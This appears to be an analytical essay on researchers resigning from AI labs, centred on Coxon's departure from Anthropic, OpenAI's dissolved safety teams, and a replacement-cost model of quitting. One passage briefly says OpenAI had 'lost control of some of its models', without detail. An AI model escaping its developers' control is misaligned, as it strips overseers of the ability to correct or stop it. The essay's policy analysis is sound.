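A chief executive has little reason to give a public critic credit, so his stated reasons don't establish whether Coxon influenced the essay. Dated drafts would help, because if most of the essay existed before 8 September, Coxon affected at most its timing and readership. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks the essay continued a pattern dating from Anthropic's founding in 2021, in which the company presents itself as the safe one by warning about the danger.

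Amodei made a new commitment that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the evaluators had started work by November. Amodei also proposed that the law should require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

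None of this meets Coxon's main demand. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. But Amodei wrote in September that pacing didn't mean halting training, and in November that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially since Anthropic was winning the race.

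Outside critics got a quicker concession in October. Anthropic promised to revise its leaked draft bill after AI safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The critics won this promise without anyone having to resign. They had a specific text to object to, and the company could satisfy them by changing it.

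### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the team and was moving its members into other research groups. John Schulman took over alignment work but left for Anthropic that August. When Miles Brundage resigned in October, OpenAI also disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for very powerful AI.

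Leike's team was struggling to get computing power before he resigned, so the company's priorities may have caused both his departure and the team's closure. If he had stayed, OpenAI might still have dissolved the team or kept it short of computing power.

Later in May 2024, OpenAI's board also set up a Safety and Security Committee, and in August Sam Altman renewed the promise of computing power for safety, though in looser terms. The resignations and bad publicity may have prompted both steps. But OpenAI announced the committee as it began training its next major model, which would have been a natural time to create one anyway.

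Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its research. OpenAI still had safety staff in 2026, including David Robinson until he resigned. To measure the damage, an outsider would need to know how many people worked on long-term safety before and after May 2024 and how much computing power they had. OpenAI hasn't published that breakdown.

### Whether others followed Coxon

Coxon urged other lab researchers to reconsider their work, but no wave of resignations is known to have followed. Robinson left OpenAI that autumn, but he said he left because of OpenAI's own carelessness. Thariq left Anthropic in October and praised its mission.

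Outsiders would not be able to detect a small wave of resignations. If OpenAI has 4,000 employees and loses 18% of them a year, about 166 people leave in any 12 weeks. Chance alone would typically move that figure up or down by about 13, so ten extra resignations wouldn't stand out. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November gave employees another reason to leave, which makes any later rise in departures there even harder to interpret.

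Resignations may also be the wrong measure of Coxon's influence. Nolan describes him as calling on other employees to follow his lead, but people can "call for different conditions", as he put it, without quitting. Besides his colleagues at Anthropic, two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that they also thought the labs should slow down, according to paddo. If such posts count, his appeal had some effect within days, though most of those who responded probably held these views already.

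### Arguing without leaving

The most prominent example of voice without exit is the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei later echoed in his title. Its signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and nobody had to give up a job or shares to sign. The support of senior people made the letter more influential but less of a rebellion, because it was partly a request by the companies' own leaders for help with a race that none of them wanted to be the only one to leave.

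Pachocki called for "extreme caution" a day or two before Coxon posted anything, and said he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Yet on 28 August, soon after its two-week halt, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, despite the letter and Pachocki's concern.

Researchers may have had more success with their companies' politics. Curi reports that OpenAI's researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that promotes AI, after some researchers openly criticised it.

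OpenAI says its policy positions depend on how fast its technology is advancing, not on internal debate. Its executives were also adapting to a political backlash that would have put pressure on them even if every researcher had kept quiet. The researchers' account and the company's are both somewhat self-serving, since people tend to overrate their own influence and companies prefer not to admit that staff can sway them. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but that source was frustrated with the company's changes of position and had a motive to exaggerate.

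If researchers do have this influence, it is probably because they might leave. Curi quotes an OpenAI investor who thinks chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. This is Hirschman's point that easy exit can strengthen voice. It also means that employees who are easier to replace have less say.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. That may be right, but a company that had just lost control of some of its models also had good reason to be strict about information. To judge the motive, we would need to know what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had ever been more lenient with someone who hadn't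 criticised it. Whatever the reason, colleagues who heard about the dismissals may be more careful about what they say.

### The replacement argument

Many people doubt that quitting achieves anything, because the lab can hire someone else. The effect of a resignation on a lab's work is

leaver's contribution − replacement's contribution

The table uses invented points for a year's work.

| Who quits | Leaver | Replacement | What the lab loses |
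|---|---|---|---|
| A capabilities researcher of ordinary ability | 10 | 9 | 1 point of capabilities work |
| A scarce capabilities researcher | 30 | 20 | 10 points of capabilities work |
| A safety researcher whose lab hires an equal | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| A safety researcher whose post stays empty | 10 | 0 | 10 points of safety work |

Capabilities researchers who are hard to replace slow a lab the most by leaving, though the lab will also offer them the most to stay. Someone who wants AI to slow down should welcome these departures but worry when a lab loses a safety researcher who is hard to replace. A lab has to fill its capabilities posts to keep up with its rivals, but it can leave a safety post empty for a while without losing a customer. It might also replace a safety researcher with someone equally skilled who is less willing to object, and the points in the table wouldn't show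 that loss.

The formula understates the effect on the whole field when the replacement comes from a rival. Suppose the scarce researcher, worth 30 points, leaves lab A, and lab A replaces them with someone from lab B who is worth 20. Lab B then hires a graduate worth 12 who would otherwise have worked outside AI. Lab A loses 10 points and lab B loses 8, so the field loses 18, which is the researcher's 30 minus the graduate's 12. This assumes people do equally good work wherever they are, which often isn't true.

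Replacements also get worse as more people leave. When one ordinary researcher quits, the lab loses a single point, but if 50 quit together, it will soon run out of candidates worth 9. A group resignation can therefore have a much larger effect than the same number of people leaving one by one over several years. But quitting will slow the lab less if AI can do most of a leaver's job, and Amodei writes that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of models.

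When a safety researcher leaves a lab, the effect on the total amount of safety work also depends on what they do next. Suppose they did 10 points of safety work at the lab and their replacement does 6, so the lab loses 4. If they then do 5 points of work at an auditing organisation, the total rises by 1, but if they can do only 3 there because they no longer have access to the best models, it falls by 1.

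Coxon was a capabilities researcher. If he was of ordinary ability, his departure probably had a tiny direct effect on Anthropic. Persuading two similar colleagues to quit too would have tripled that effect. Almost all of his influence, good or bad, must have come from what he said.

### The case for staying and the case for leaving

Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science and Coxon trained its models, so each may have made the right choice for his own job even though they agree about the danger. People at the labs usually give a different reason for staying, that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic argued this in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks.

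The best reply is that every competitor can say the same about the others, so nobody slows down. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

Amodei argues, more hopefully, that a careful company makes its rivals more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

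This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and nobody has checked it against the rejected companies' decisions. If it is true, it also supports leaving. A lab that changes its behaviour because a recruit explains why they turned it down should also take notice when an employee quits, provided the employee explains why.

Access to the models is a stronger reason for safety researchers to stay. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. People outside the labs usually can't study a model's training closely. But Anthropic's embedded evaluators now have employee-like access without being employees. If other labs do the same, safety researchers will be able to leave and keep much of that access. Pretraining researchers can't use this argument unless they think making models more capable is the way to make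 them safe. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested something close to this, saying they hope more powerful models will work out how to build safer ones.

The main argument for leaving is that a few private companies shouldn't be deciding whether to begin the final stage of AI development. Coxon wrote that nobody should begin it from "a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. In reply to this kind of criticism, Amodei says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. On that view, the risk would be worse if the careful ones left. He also points to the harm delay would do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

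Neither side has disproved the other's view. Even if Amodei is right that careful people lower the risk, Coxon could be right that they have no authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

People also leave so that the public will believe them. But Hubinger and Samuel Marks gave warnings as stark as Coxon's while still working at Anthropic, and their words may have carried more weight because they could embarrass their employer. Someone whose lab allows that much candour doesn't need to resign to warn people. After the October dismissals, OpenAI's staff may be less sure that they have that freedom.

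Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 and that the constant focus on such predictions has made it harder to deal with the damage AI is already doing. He still defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. If Marcus is right, people who leave AI labs do the most good by describing what they saw there, which outsiders can't see, rather than by predicting the future.
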